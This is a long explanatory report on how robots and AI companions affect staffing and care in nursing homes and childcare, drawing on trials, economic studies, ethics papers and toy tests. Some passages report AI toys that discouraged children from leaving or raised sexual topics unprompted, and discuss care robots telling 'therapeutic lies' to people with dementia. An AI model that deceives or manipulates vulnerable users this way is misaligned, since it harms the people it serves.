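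Before a robot lifts people unsupervised, its makers will have to show that accidents are extremely rare. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 lifts, they would need about 3,000 lifts without a failure, or 75 days' work at 40 lifts a day. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 lifts, they would need about 300,000, which would take one robot 20 years or 100 robots 75 days. A carer would have to stand beside every robot during those tests.

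## What robots did to staffing and care in Japanese nursing homes

Two studies by overlapping teams of economists tried to measure how robots changed staffing and care in Japanese nursing homes. Neither found that homes with robots employed fewer care workers overall, but the evidence that robots led homes to hire more people is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

### Using subsidies as a natural experiment

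Eggleston and colleagues published the more ambitious study in August 2026. It uses a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26 percent of which had at least one robot. Fifteen percent had monitors and 8 percent had lifting aids.

Homes with robots employed 47.7 care workers on average, compared with 40.4 in homes without. But they had more residents with severe disabilities and were more likely to be raising pay to keep staff. After adjusting for these and many other differences, the study found about 4 percent more care workers in homes with robots, a difference that could be due to chance.

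Even the adjusted comparison could mislead. A home that cannot find staff may buy robots to cope, which would make robots appear to reduce employment. A well-run home may attract staff and also tend to buy new equipment, which would make robots appear to increase employment.

The researchers therefore needed something that led some homes to buy robots but was otherwise unrelated to staffing, and they chose subsidies. Each prefecture planned how many robots to subsidize in 2017, from none to slightly more than one per nursing home, with an average of 0.21. One more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had a robot by 43 percentage points. If the plans affected staffing only through robots, any remaining staffing difference between generous and less generous prefectures must come from the robots. Economists call a factor used this way an instrumental variable.

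By the study's estimates, a prefecture that planned the average number of robots would have about 9 percentage points more homes with robots than one that planned none, and about 2.5 percent more care workers per home. Under the method, the few extra homes with robots account for the whole staffing difference, so a small difference between prefectures implies a large increase in staff at each of those homes.

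### More staff on flexible contracts

| Staff | Simple comparison | Subsidy-based estimate, in log points | Subsidy-based estimate, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% | 0.278 | +32% |
| All nurses | +7% | 0.388 | +47% |
| All staff | +6% | 0.255 | +29% |
| Non-regular care workers | +8% | 1.062 | +189% |
| Non-regular nurses | +4% | 0.784 | +119% |
| Regular care workers | +3% | −0.078 | −8% |

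Eggleston and colleagues read log points, which are differences between natural logarithms, as percentages. This is nearly right for small numbers but not for large ones. An estimate of x log points means a proportional change of e^x − 1, so 0.278 is an increase of 32 percent, not 28. They write that robots roughly doubled the number of non-regular care workers, but 1.062 log points means nearly three times as many.

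All of the increase is in non-regular workers, who have temporary or flexible contracts with fewer benefits. Many work part-time. The estimates for regular staff are slightly negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Managers of homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem, though the plausible range is wide, from about 2 to 50 points. The share of care workers who left did not change detectably, and neither did revenue growth or the hiring of immigrants. Homes with robots were more likely to employ immigrants, but the subsidy-based estimate provides no evidence that the robots were the reason.

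### Why the effect is probably smaller

The average home had about 12 non-regular care workers, so nearly tripling that number would add more than 20 people to a home with 68 residents. It is hard to see how a home could afford them. The usual subsidy in 2017 was at most 100,000 yen per robot, or about 100 hours of a care worker's pay. Homes also had little room to raise revenue, since the government fixes prices and custodial homes, where most residents stay for life, were already 97 percent full.

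The subsidy-based estimate for care workers is more than six times the simple estimate. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with trouble hiring were more likely to buy robots, which would make the simple estimate too low. That is plausible, but the subsidies may also have been linked to staffing in some other way.

One possible connection is how officials set the subsidies. According to a May 2026 working paper by Eggleston and colleagues, municipalities first asked nursing homes whether they planned to adopt robots, then based their own plans on the answers. A prefecture with many ambitious homes would therefore plan more subsidies, and those homes may hire more staff anyway.

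The subsidies came from a fund that also paid for other improvements to long-term care. The researchers adjusted for spending on recruitment and facilities, and found no significant differences in local labour markets between prefectures with and without subsidies, but with only 47 prefectures they could easily have missed a difference that matters. If other local help raised staffing by just 1 percent in a prefecture with average robot plans, it would account for about two-fifths of the estimated effect on care workers.

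The result also depends on adjusting for how many residents each home has and how much care they need. The Eggleston and colleagues working paper gives an estimate for care workers of −0.045 log points before that adjustment and 0.284 after it. The adjustment is reasonable because larger homes need more staff. But such a big jump implies that the subsidies were associated with homes having fewer residents and about the same number of staff, rather than with homes hiring more staff. Robots might have let those homes keep more staff per resident, but so might anything else that made homes smaller in those prefectures.

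When the researchers applied the method to lifting aids alone, they estimated an increase of 2.936 log points in the number of non-regular care workers, which would mean about 19 times as many. The estimate is this large because the calculation attributes the whole effect of the subsidies to a machine that few homes bought. The method cannot separate the effects of different types of robot.

In the study's favour, the estimates barely change when the researchers use the 2016 subsidy plans instead, or adjust for a home's other services. But neither check would account for a lasting difference between prefectures. The researchers tried to repeat the analysis with 2018 data, but subsidies had spread too widely for the method to work.

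Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* says the researchers could "confidently isolate" the effects of robots. The research article is more cautious. It concludes that robots "may not reduce jobs" and notes that the survey did not record hours worked. If a home replaced one full-time carer with two half-time carers, its headcount would rise but residents would get the same amount of care.

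### The missing result on nurses' pay

Eggleston and colleagues reported in the 2021 version of their study that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly wages by about 22 percent. They suggested that nurses worked fewer night shifts because monitors had reduced the need for night rounds, or that more nurses had gone part-time. Wages also fell by 7.7 percentage points as a share of the homes' revenue.

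The August 2026 article leaves out both results, although it says that robots do not necessarily harm workers. An appendix to the May 2026 working paper by Eggleston and colleagues still shows nurses' monthly pay lower by 0.269 log points, or about 24 percent. The effect on care workers' pay was close to zero, perhaps because they already earned little more than the minimum wage.

The study has no data on hours, so it is unclear whether nurses earned less because they gave up night shifts, which they may have been happy to do, or because they were paid less for the same hours, which would leave them worse off. The pay estimate relies on the same subsidies as the staffing estimates, so doubts about one apply to the other. The simple comparison found no difference in nurses' monthly pay.

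If the results on staff numbers, revenue and wages were all correct, homes would have employed many more people while spending a smaller share of their revenue on wages. The average worker would have earned much less, probably for fewer hours. The rise in headcount is therefore even weaker evidence of a rise in care.

### Bed sores, restraints and falls

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) used their own surveys from early 2020 and 2022, which covered staffing and quality of care. The paper appeared in *Labour Economics* in 2025.

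The staffing differences were much smaller than in the subsidy study. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists report that doubling the number of monitors was associated with a 3 percent rise in caregivers, or about 1.2 extra people. Homes averaged 7.7 monitors in 2020. The estimate measures the effect of adding more robots rather than of having any, but a gain of one or two workers is easier to believe than a gain of 13.

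Staff turnover fell as homes adopted more robots, especially among non-regular workers. Lee told the Kellogg Institute that robots were associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced workers and less demand for experienced ones.

Homes with more robots, particularly monitors, used fewer restraints and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity, Revenue* (2024) reports a 26 percent reduction in pressure ulcers and a 7 percent reduction in night-time falls. With monitors, staff may be more willing to leave a resident unrestrained because a sensor will alert them when she gets up, and they could use the time saved on rounds to turn people in bed.

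Robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. The robots may have been hard for frail residents to use, but residents may also have walked more because they had help. Residents who stay in bed rarely fall, so a useful comparison would be falls per hour of walking.

All of these results are correlations. Following the same homes over time rules out explanations based on differences that never change, such as a home's location, but not those based on other changes made when the robots arrived. A new manager might buy monitors, retrain staff and discourage restraints in the same year. The surveys also began just before the pandemic, which disrupted staffing and care in ways that are hard to adjust for fully. Homes reported their own results, and those proud of their new equipment may have been more willing to answer.

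### Saved minutes and looser staffing rules

Trials that measured time found more modest effects. In a government pilot in 40 nursing homes, described by Eggleston and colleagues, managers reported that monitors let one worker do tasks that had needed several, but that the tasks did not take less time. In the health ministry's trials, monitors saved 17 minutes a night, only 3.5 percent of a shift. Savings this small could make a night less tiring, but they would not let most homes manage with one fewer worker.

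The law also limits what homes can do with saved time. Japanese nursing homes must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, counted as full-time equivalents. The government has begun to relax such rules for homes that use technology. In 2021 it let custodial homes with a monitor for every resident employ somewhat fewer night staff. Since April 2024, some private residential homes that use monitors and other technology have needed only 0.9 workers for every three residents, if they can show that care and working conditions have not suffered. Under this rule, a home with 60 residents can employ the equivalent of 18 full-time workers instead of 20.

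That 10 percent reduction is almost three times the saving measured for monitors at night, so a home would have to save the rest in other ways, for example by using record-keeping software or giving cleaning to assistants. Otherwise, the remaining staff would have to work harder or residents would get less attention.

The change may make little difference to many homes. Eggleston and colleagues found an average of one care worker or nurse for every 1.2 residents in custodial homes and for every 1.5 in skilled nursing facilities, which provide rehabilitation. These figures exaggerate how far homes exceed the minimum, because they count part-timers as whole workers and can include staff who provide day care or home visits. But most homes probably employ more than the minimum because residents need the help, and a lower minimum doesn't change that need. The change matters more to homes that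 are short of staff and at risk of breaking the rule, or that want to cut costs.

### Homes with other owners, workers or robots

All the homes in the 2017 study were non-profit, as Japanese law requires for these types of home, so they had no shareholders pressing them to turn saved time into profit. American nursing homes are more often for-profit and part of a chain. Government programs set the price for about three-quarters of American residents, according to Eggleston and colleagues, so an owner usually cannot charge more for better care and may prefer to cut staff. Legal staffing minimums and competition for residents limit those cuts, but the Japanese evidence shows little about how well they do so.

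Japan's shortage of care workers also matters. In the years before the study, employers in long-term care had about twice as many openings per applicant as employers in general. If a robot makes the job less exhausting, a home with unfilled posts can fill some of them, and employment rises even though each task needs less labour. A home that already has all the staff it wants is more likely to use the saved time to employ fewer people, unless it can take more residents or someone pays for better care.

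The robots used in 2017 mostly watched residents or helped workers lift them, so workers still did nearly all the hands-on care. Eggleston and colleagues think the results are relevant to the United States, South Korea and China, where homes are only starting to adopt such machines. The results are much less informative about robots that could take residents to the toilet or wash and dress them without a worker in the room. A home with robots like that could look after the same number of residents without replacing carers who quit.

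## Talking machines as company for older people

Most of the robots in Japanese nursing homes help with physical care. Other machines offer company, which looks like the hardest part of care to automate. A widow who lives alone may want someone to talk to in the evening, and a resident with dementia may need comfort many times a day. Several trials have tested whether these machines help, but few have checked whether users then see less of other people.

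### Three kinds of companion

Paro, the robotic seal that Wright saw at Sakura, weighs about as much as a newborn baby. According to *Granny and the robots*, an ethics paper by Amanda and Noel Sharkey, it can tell light from dark and detect whether someone is holding, stroking or hitting it. It responds by moving its tail, opening and closing its eyes and making seal-like noises. It can learn to respond to its name, but it cannot talk.

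Tabletop companions often speak first. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, has a screen beside a lamp-like head that moves as it speaks. It might ask its owner how she slept and suggest a walk. South Korea's Hyodol is a soft doll meant to resemble a grandchild. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* explains that it speaks when someone pets it or holds its hand, plays songs and quizzes, and reminds users about meals and medicine. It asks users to hold its hand once they have taken their pills. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* reports that South Korea subsidizes public healthcare institutions that adopt such technology, partly because care workers are scarce. The paper also describes a new chatbot version of Hyodol.

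A chatbot built on a language model composes each reply from the conversation so far, so it can discuss almost anything. A phone agent adds speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and can call someone at a set time. If it stores notes from earlier calls, it can ask on Thursday about a hospital appointment they mentioned on Monday.

### Paro with and without its batteries

The largest trial of Paro, a robotic seal, measured how much of its effect comes from being a robot. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned nine homes to Paro, ten to Paro with its robotic features switched off, and nine to usual care. Three times a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed the seal to each resident in the first two groups, left, and came back 15 minutes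 later.

The table gives the main differences in standard deviations. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect and 0.6 as a medium one.

| Outcome | Paro vs switched-off Paro | Paro vs usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | not applicable |
| Talking to the seal | 0.29 more | not applicable |
| Pleasure | no clear difference | 0.20 more |
| Agitation seen on video | no clear difference | 0.12 less |
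| Agitation rated by staff | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The robot held residents' attention better than the toy, but did not clearly improve their mood or calm them more than the toy did. Part of its small advantage over usual care may have come from the research assistant who brought it, since nobody brought anything to residents in the usual care group. The staff ratings are less reliable than the video because many staff did not complete the form.

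Much of the effect came from novelty. Residents with Paro showed more pleasure than those receiving usual care, by 0.78 standard deviations in the first week, 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions stopped, the difference had disappeared. A few residents became angry, for example when Paro interrupted what they were doing or when the assistant took it away. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that Paro "should not be used to replace staff time".

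Later research has not settled whether Paro reduces agitation. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pooled four Paro studies with 484 people and found a reduction of 0.32 standard deviations, but the plausible range includes no effect. An earlier analysis of 14 studies of Paro and other robots, summarized in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, found less agitation, better mood and more social interaction, but no change in depression or quality of life.

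*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* examined Paro's effect on carers. It assigned six group homes, with 85 participants, to one or three sessions a week for a month. With three sessions a week, carers' burden scores fell by 3.3 points, but the improvement in residents' symptoms could have been due to chance. Every home had Paro, so there was no comparison without it, and with only six homes, other differences between them could explain the result.

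### Loneliness and depression

The evidence on talking machines is weaker. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled eight randomized trials with 611 people and found a small reduction in depression (0.25 standard deviations) and no clear effect on loneliness. Only three of the trials measured loneliness, and their results varied so much that the pooled estimate is compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase in loneliness.

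Even the result on depression is weak evidence about the value of machines as company. Two of the eight trials, with 277 of the participants, tested cognitive training, and one of those used a computer program with no companion. Gou and colleagues found more consistent effects from cognitive programs than from those meant to provide companionship.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from 17 studies of talking machines used by older people without dementia. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations and depression by 0.46. But these figures compare the same people before and after, without a control group, and people who are lonely when they join a study often feel somewhat better a few weeks later even without help.

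Only one of the 17 studies used a language model. It compared an early version of ChatGPT with mindfulness therapy, and just four people completed the ChatGPT course, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?* Participants said ChatGPT felt robotic. Current models hold much better conversations, so these reviews provide very little evidence of what a good phone agent could do now.

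The best recent trial of a talking machine for loneliness tested a robot that relayed messages from people. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people who lived alone in or near Tokyo. Half got BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks. When someone spoke to it, a trained operator heard the message and wrote a reply, which the robot read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and relatives could send messages too.

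Loneliness, measured on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group than in the control group. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that a seven-point difference would be meaningful. The participants knew whether they had the robot, and the control group got nothing in its place, so some of the gain may have come from the attention that comes with being in a study.

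It is doubtful that the result also applies to fully automated robots, though Murayama and Takase think it probably does. Participants told them that human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic, and a 90-year-old woman found talking to BOCCO reassuring because it was like talking to a person.

User surveys tend to produce much more impressive results than trials. New York State's Office for the Aging, which gives ElliQ to older residents, announced in 2023 that the device had reduced loneliness by 95 percent. Figures like this usually come from asking people who kept a device whether it helped, with no comparison group. In the Tokyo trial, 76 percent of users were satisfied with the service, but the effect on loneliness was only about 5 percent of the scale's range.

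Hyodol's record is also mixed. *Mysterious cohabitation* cites studies that link the doll with fewer depressive symptoms and better use of medicines. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes another study in which some groups of users became less lonely and depressed, but the changes could be due to chance.

### Is it wrong to comfort someone with a machine?

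*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that using robots as companions is unethical even when it makes people happier. People want others to love and care for them, not just to believe that others do. Since a robot doesn't care about anyone, a woman who feels loved by one is mistaken, and her life has not gone better in the way she wanted. Whoever gave her the robot to produce that feeling has manipulated her, however kind the motive. Sparrow and Sparrow compare the robot to a virtual reality machine that simulates a better life, which most people would refuse to enter permanently.

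The Sharkeys reply in *Granny and the robots* that people can enjoy a robot without being deceived. Someone can talk to a robotic dog while knowing that it is a machine, much as readers cry over characters they know are invented. The paper cites an experiment in which children still regarded two robots as possible friends after researchers had shown them how the robots worked. Moyle and colleagues' trial gives this reply some support. Residents were about as calm and content with a switched-off seal as with a working one, so holding something soft may be comforting whether or not it seems alive.

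But people with severe dementia may not be able to pretend knowingly. Moyle and colleagues' participants averaged about 7 out of 30 on a cognitive test, so many may have been unable to say what Paro was. The Sharkeys' reply therefore applies least to the people who provided the best evidence on companion robots.

Human carers sometimes lie to people with dementia. If a resident asks for her dead mother, a carer may say that her mother will come tomorrow, because the truth would make the resident grieve again. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) calls these "therapeutic lies" and points out that better language models make it more feasible for robots to tell them. A carer can judge from the resident's face whether the lie is helping, while a chatbot might repeat it every evening to thousands of people, under a policy that their families never saw.

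Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) later took a more critical view, arguing that a robot's appearance and behaviour can make it seem to feel or think. This illusion encourages people to trust the robot too much and to use it as a companion for vulnerable people. They suggest legislation to prevent the harm.

Sparrow and Sparrow objected in 2006 that no robot could simulate emotion well enough to interest a normal adult for more than a few hours. Chatbots can now do so for months, so this practical objection no longer holds, and their ethical objection is more pressing. Someone answering the phone might mistake a synthetic voice for a person's, though the agent could avoid this by identifying itself at the start of each call, at least with people who will remember.

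### Visits, staff time and empty hours

A companion machine can replace time with other people, add to it, or fill hours when nobody would have been there. Sparrow and Sparrow cite 1999 Australian figures showing that older people who lived alone spent over 79 percent of their waking time by themselves. For someone awake 16 hours a day, that is more than twelve and a half hours, so an hour with a chatbot need not replace an hour with another person.

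A talking machine could still give other people a reason to stay away. *Granny and the robots* imagines a family saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". Fetterolf and colleagues give the fictional example of Isaiah, an 80-year-old with dementia whose son lives in another state. The son uses an app to check how often his father talks to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and finds frequent conversations reassuring. But they might also mean that Isaiah is lonely or confused.

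Care homes also have a financial motive. Sparrow and Sparrow report that staff accounted for 75 to 80 percent of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high needs, and that homes had few ways to raise more revenue. They expect managers to use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intend. The Japanese studies of monitors and lifting machines found no such cuts, but staff still did most of the talking when those machines were used.

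Sparrow and Sparrow also worry about machines that don't talk. For some older people, the cleaner is one of the few people they see, so replacing the cleaner with a robot vacuum could leave them with less conversation. A cleaner who asks where to put the photographs also gives the owner a say in how her home looks and shows that her wishes matter to somebody.

Robots can lead to more human contact. *Granny and the robots* describes an 84-year-old man who talked to his children much more after he got a robotic dog, and care home residents who talked to each other more when Paro, a robotic seal, was there. These are individual cases and small studies, but they suggest that a shared robot may affect people differently from one that a person uses alone.

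Few studies have measured how older people's contact with other people changes once they have a talking machine. None of the 17 studies in Satake and colleagues' review used a validated measure of social isolation. *A scoping review of generative AI* describes a two-month study of 60 people living alone, which reported that social isolation improved among those with a care robot. This is encouraging, but an isolation score does not necessarily measure how often people have visitors.

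Murayama and Takase asked how often participants met or phoned friends and relatives. Contacts rose from 36.6 to 36.8 a month in the robot group and from 37.3 to 37.4 in the control group. The trial was too small to rule out a drop of 7.6 contacts a month, about a fifth, and four weeks may be too short for a family to change its habits. Confusingly, the researchers also list as a limitation that they did not collect data on how often participants had contact with their families.

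Research on other groups doesn't settle whether chatbots displace human contact for older people. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds that they have done so for some groups of users, but that nobody has measured the size of the effect across the population.

The Tokyo robot did not remove the need for labour either. Participants exchanged messages with it an average of 5.5 times a day. If an operator took two minutes over each reply, one person working steadily for eight hours could answer about 44 users. That is far more people than a home visitor could see, but the service still needs staff overnight. A language model would remove most of the labour cost, but users would no longer be exchanging messages with a person.

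Supporters of companion machines often say that the alternative is no company at all. That may be true for now for a woman whose only son lives abroad, but Sparrow and Sparrow object that it misrepresents the choice facing society, which could pay for more human care instead. At the median wage, an hour a week with an American aide costs about $900 a year, before agency costs. A public payer that buys a chatbot because nobody is available to visit may be responding to a shortage that it helped create by paying low rates for care.

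### Human or machine company

Older people's stated preferences depend on the choice researchers offer them. *A scoping review of generative AI* describes interviews about a companion robot with 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. The interviewees liked the idea of company but worried about privacy, slow or shallow conversation, and the robot replacing human contact. Family carers in *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* had a similar concern, and gave the risk of loneliness as a reason not to use robots.

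People may also change their minds after living with a machine. A Japanese care home director quoted in *Granny and the robots* said residents lost interest in a talking robot after about a month and that "stuffed animals are more popular". But the Sharkeys suggest that some people might prefer a machine for help with the toilet or a bath, where having a human helper can be embarrassing, and those people could still reasonably want human company at meals.

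Sparrow and Sparrow propose that a representative group of older people meet, have time to question both robot makers and critics, and then vote. The options would have to include real alternatives, such as shorter visits from a person. An older woman might prefer an hour a week with a regular visitor to a chatbot available all day, but a survey that offers only the chatbot or nothing would record her as wanting the chatbot.

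## Machines in childcare

Companies sell talking machines for children, and a few have advertised robots as nannies. But besides keeping a small child company, somebody has to feed her, change her and stop her from swallowing a bead. Machines will substantially lower the price of childcare only if they let one adult look after more children.

### What a fifth baby saves

Suppose a nursery has one worker for every four infants, pays $16 an hour and is open 50 hours a week. Wages for each post come to $41,600 a year, or $10,400 per child, before rent, food and management. With five infants per worker, the wage cost per child falls to $8,320, a saving of 20 percent. The nursery could instead keep that cost at $10,400 and raise the wage to $20 an hour.

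The saving is much smaller in larger groups. With ten four-year-olds per worker, wages cost $4,160 per child, and an eleventh child lowers that by only $378. The largest savings would therefore be for babies, who need the most physical care. But the experts in Lehdonvirta and colleagues' study gave physical childcare one of the lowest scores for automation.

A government can raise the number of children allowed per worker without any new machines. In September 2023, England raised its limit for two-year-olds from four per worker to five.

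Cutting paperwork saves far less. If each worker in the infant room spends half an hour a day on records, software that did all of that work would save at most $520 per child a year, or 5 percent. The nursery would save this money only if it could pay for fewer hours, and it usually can't, because staffing rules require workers to be in the room whether or not they have notes to write.

### Software for nursery staff

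Nursery apps record feeds, naps and nappy changes, and send photographs to parents. Newer ones use a language model to turn a rough note into a written observation or a message home. A worker who sees a two-year-old stack six cups can dictate a sentence and get back a paragraph about hand-eye coordination. She still has to check it, because the model may describe progress she didn't see.

Such software could improve care without making it cheaper if staff spent the saved time with children, but there is little evidence on whether they do. A proper test would compare the minutes staff spend talking and playing with children before and after a nursery adopts the software.

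The closest good evidence comes from English secondary schools. In a trial published by the Education Endowment Foundation in 2024, science teachers who used ChatGPT spent about 25 fewer minutes a week planning lessons. That would be less than 1 percent of the nursery's 50-hour week. If reports become easier to write, parents may also expect more reports, and a worker taking a photograph for the app is not watching the other children.

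### Monitors, cots and screens

A baby monitor lets a parent cook or work in another room while the baby sleeps, but somebody has to come when the baby wakes. The Snoo, the best-known automatic cot, responds to crying by rocking faster and playing louder white noise, and stops after a few minutes if the baby doesn't settle. It may save a parent some trips at night, but somebody still has to feed the baby.

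Parents use screens far more than robots to keep children busy. Surveys suggest that American children aged two to four spend about two hours a day on screens. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) note that children become restless in front of a television, so a parent has to keep checking on them or work in the same room. They argue that to be worth buying, a robot nanny would have to let parents stay away for longer than a television does.

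### From robot nannies to AI toys

Japanese and South Korean companies were already trying to build childcare robots. NEC's PaPeRo had cameras in its eyes that sent pictures to a parent's phone, and children could wear sensors that it used to locate them. When a conversation became too difficult, PaPeRo made a joke or danced. The South Korean robot iRobi responded to 1,000 words of voice commands. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a robot is much like a portable baby monitor if a parent has to watch the child through it.

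Sharkey's *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* reports that in trials of two robots, PaPeRo and Sony's QRIO, most children preferred the robot to a teddy bear. QRIO spent five months in a day care centre, where toddlers hugged it and came to treat it as a peer. But adults supervised most research of this kind, so it shows little about whether a robot could look after children on its own.

The makers of iPal, a child-sized robot from 2016, said it could keep children aged three to eight occupied for a couple of hours without an adult. The robot never became a common household product.

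Moxie, a $799 robot for children aged five to ten, was designed to help them practise social skills. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a funding round failed. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so the closure could disable every robot at once, whereas nursery workers seldom all leave together. Parents had to explain to their children that the robot might soon stop talking. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners keep theirs running.

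Talking toys such as Mattel's Hello Barbie predate language models, and *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) explains that they used much more limited AI. Newer toys can hold open-ended conversations, though not always reliably. *ELLA* (2026) describes an eight-day home trial of a storytelling robot with children aged four to six. Eight of nine children liked or loved it. The ninth decided that the robot "doesn't want to talk to me" after it misheard his request for another story. Sessions lasted just under six minutes on average. When children missed a day, parents mostly blamed lack of time, which suggests that the robot did not free up time for them.

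### Tests and bans

The consumer group US PIRG tested several AI toys for the report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The testers report that one toy discussed sexual topics at length and raised ideas they had not mentioned, and that two others sometimes discouraged them from leaving (passage reproduced by FlowingData, 2025). Common Sense Media tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 for *AI Toys* (2026) and rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable", partly because of features that create emotional attachment.

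Adult testers look for failures, so their results show what a toy can say but not how often a child would hear it. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) notes that there is still little research on how children use these toys.

In September 2026, California banned making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). The ban lasts until January 2031. New York followed in November with a five-year ban that starts after the holiday shopping season. The maximum penalty in New York is $15,000 a day for each violation (*Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*, 2026).

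Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that the bill could also cover play-based tutoring tools, and that it only postpones the question of how to make such products safe. The New York ban applies only to toys with a built-in chatbot, so a parent can still give a child a phone that has one.

### What children learn from people and machines

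Babies seem to need a person, at least to learn the sounds of a language. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) recruited 32 American nine-month-olds for 12 sessions of 25 minutes. Mandarin speakers read to and played with half of them, and English speakers did the same with the other half. The researchers then tested whether the babies would turn their heads when one Mandarin consonant changed to another that English speakers find hard to distinguish. Among the 21 who finished, the Mandarin group scored 65.7 percent and the English group 56.7 percent, with 50 percent expected from guessing. Five hours with live speakers brought the Mandarin group to about the level of babies raised in Taiwan.

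Other babies watched DVDs or heard audio recordings of the same speakers and material, but showed no sign of learning. They also paid much less attention, according to the University of Washington's *Researchers learning about language learning* (2003), so live speakers may have helped partly by holding the babies' attention. The live speakers also made eye contact and used the babies' names, which a recording cannot do. The experiment does not show whether a machine that responded to the babies would have worked. It also does not show that one adult can teach a large group, since each speaker had only one to three babies at a time.

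Older children can learn from machines that respond. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) randomly assigned 67 children aged five to eight, who were learning English as a foreign language, to read an e-book with a language model or with a parent. The children who read with the model understood the story better and learned a similar number of words. They also looked at the book more, while the children who read with a parent showed more emotion and talked more about the story.

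Cheng, Yin and colleagues found that a chatbot supported 148 Beijing children, aged nearly six on average, about as well as a human reading partner (*Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*). The benefit for comprehension was clearest among children whose language was already good, which is a drawback because the study was meant to help children from poorer families who might lack a good reading partner.

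Results for younger children are less encouraging. Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* describes a study in which children followed a robot's gaze to an object but did not learn the name the robot gave it. The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* describes another in which five-year-olds trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate person, while three-year-olds showed no preference. The tasks differed too much to establish the age at which children can start learning from machines. A chatbot that reads to five-year-olds could free a nursery worker to change a nappy, but she would still have to be there.

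### The case against robot nannies

Sharkey and Sharkey worry mainly about children under five who spend most of their time with a robot. According to attachment theory, babies form a secure bond with a carer who notices their needs and responds promptly and appropriately. A robot may detect crying, but a child who has lost a toy needs a different response from one who has been hurt by someone. If the robot keeps getting this wrong, Sharkey and Sharkey expect the child to become insecurely attached or develop a more serious disorder.

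Researchers cannot ethically test on children whether a machine could replace a human caregiver, so they rely on indirect evidence. In Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s, baby monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy and explored more bravely when it was near, but they still developed abnormally. Another study found that children aged three to five had normal stress-hormone levels with an attentive childminder, but raised levels in group care with less individual attention. This finding is also an argument against using machines so that each worker can look after more children.

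Sharkey and Sharkey's second concern is supervision. A robot that can recognize danger may also have to restrain a child. Few people would object if it stopped her from running into traffic, but it might take away her doughnut if it classified obesity as a danger. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a British case in which two parents received two-year prison sentences for leaving a 16-month-old alone for up to three hours on about three occasions, although the child was not physically harmed. Parents in the next room with a baby monitor would probably not have faced charges. The law does not specify how far away parents could go if a robot were watching.

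The third concern is deception. In one experiment, preschoolers described a robotic dog and a stuffed one in similar terms, but mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot 39 times. Sharkey and Sharkey think the illusion of life becomes harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate the robot. They don't object to the illusion in itself, since puppet shows also depend on it.

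*Interaction Studies* (2010) published their paper with 18 commentaries. In one of them, *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that companies will avoid liability by selling robots as toys or monitors. She expects parents to discover that the robots keep children busy, and to use them much like television, with an adult close enough to handle an emergency. Apart from iPal, the market has developed much as she predicted. She worries that some children may come to prefer machines because they are more predictable than people.

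In their reply, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) say they deliberately chose the extreme case to find out what could go wrong and work backwards. They accept that robot nannies are more likely to arrive gradually, as parents under pressure at work leave a child with the machine for a little longer each time.

"The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies", a 2010 paper by Noel and Amanda Sharkey, suggested that occasionally leaving a child with a robot might be no worse than a few hours of television. The commentators Carsten Zoll and Caroline Spielhagen thought it could be worse, because a machine that responds encourages a child to form a relationship with it. Others doubted that a child would become attached to a robot while people were around.

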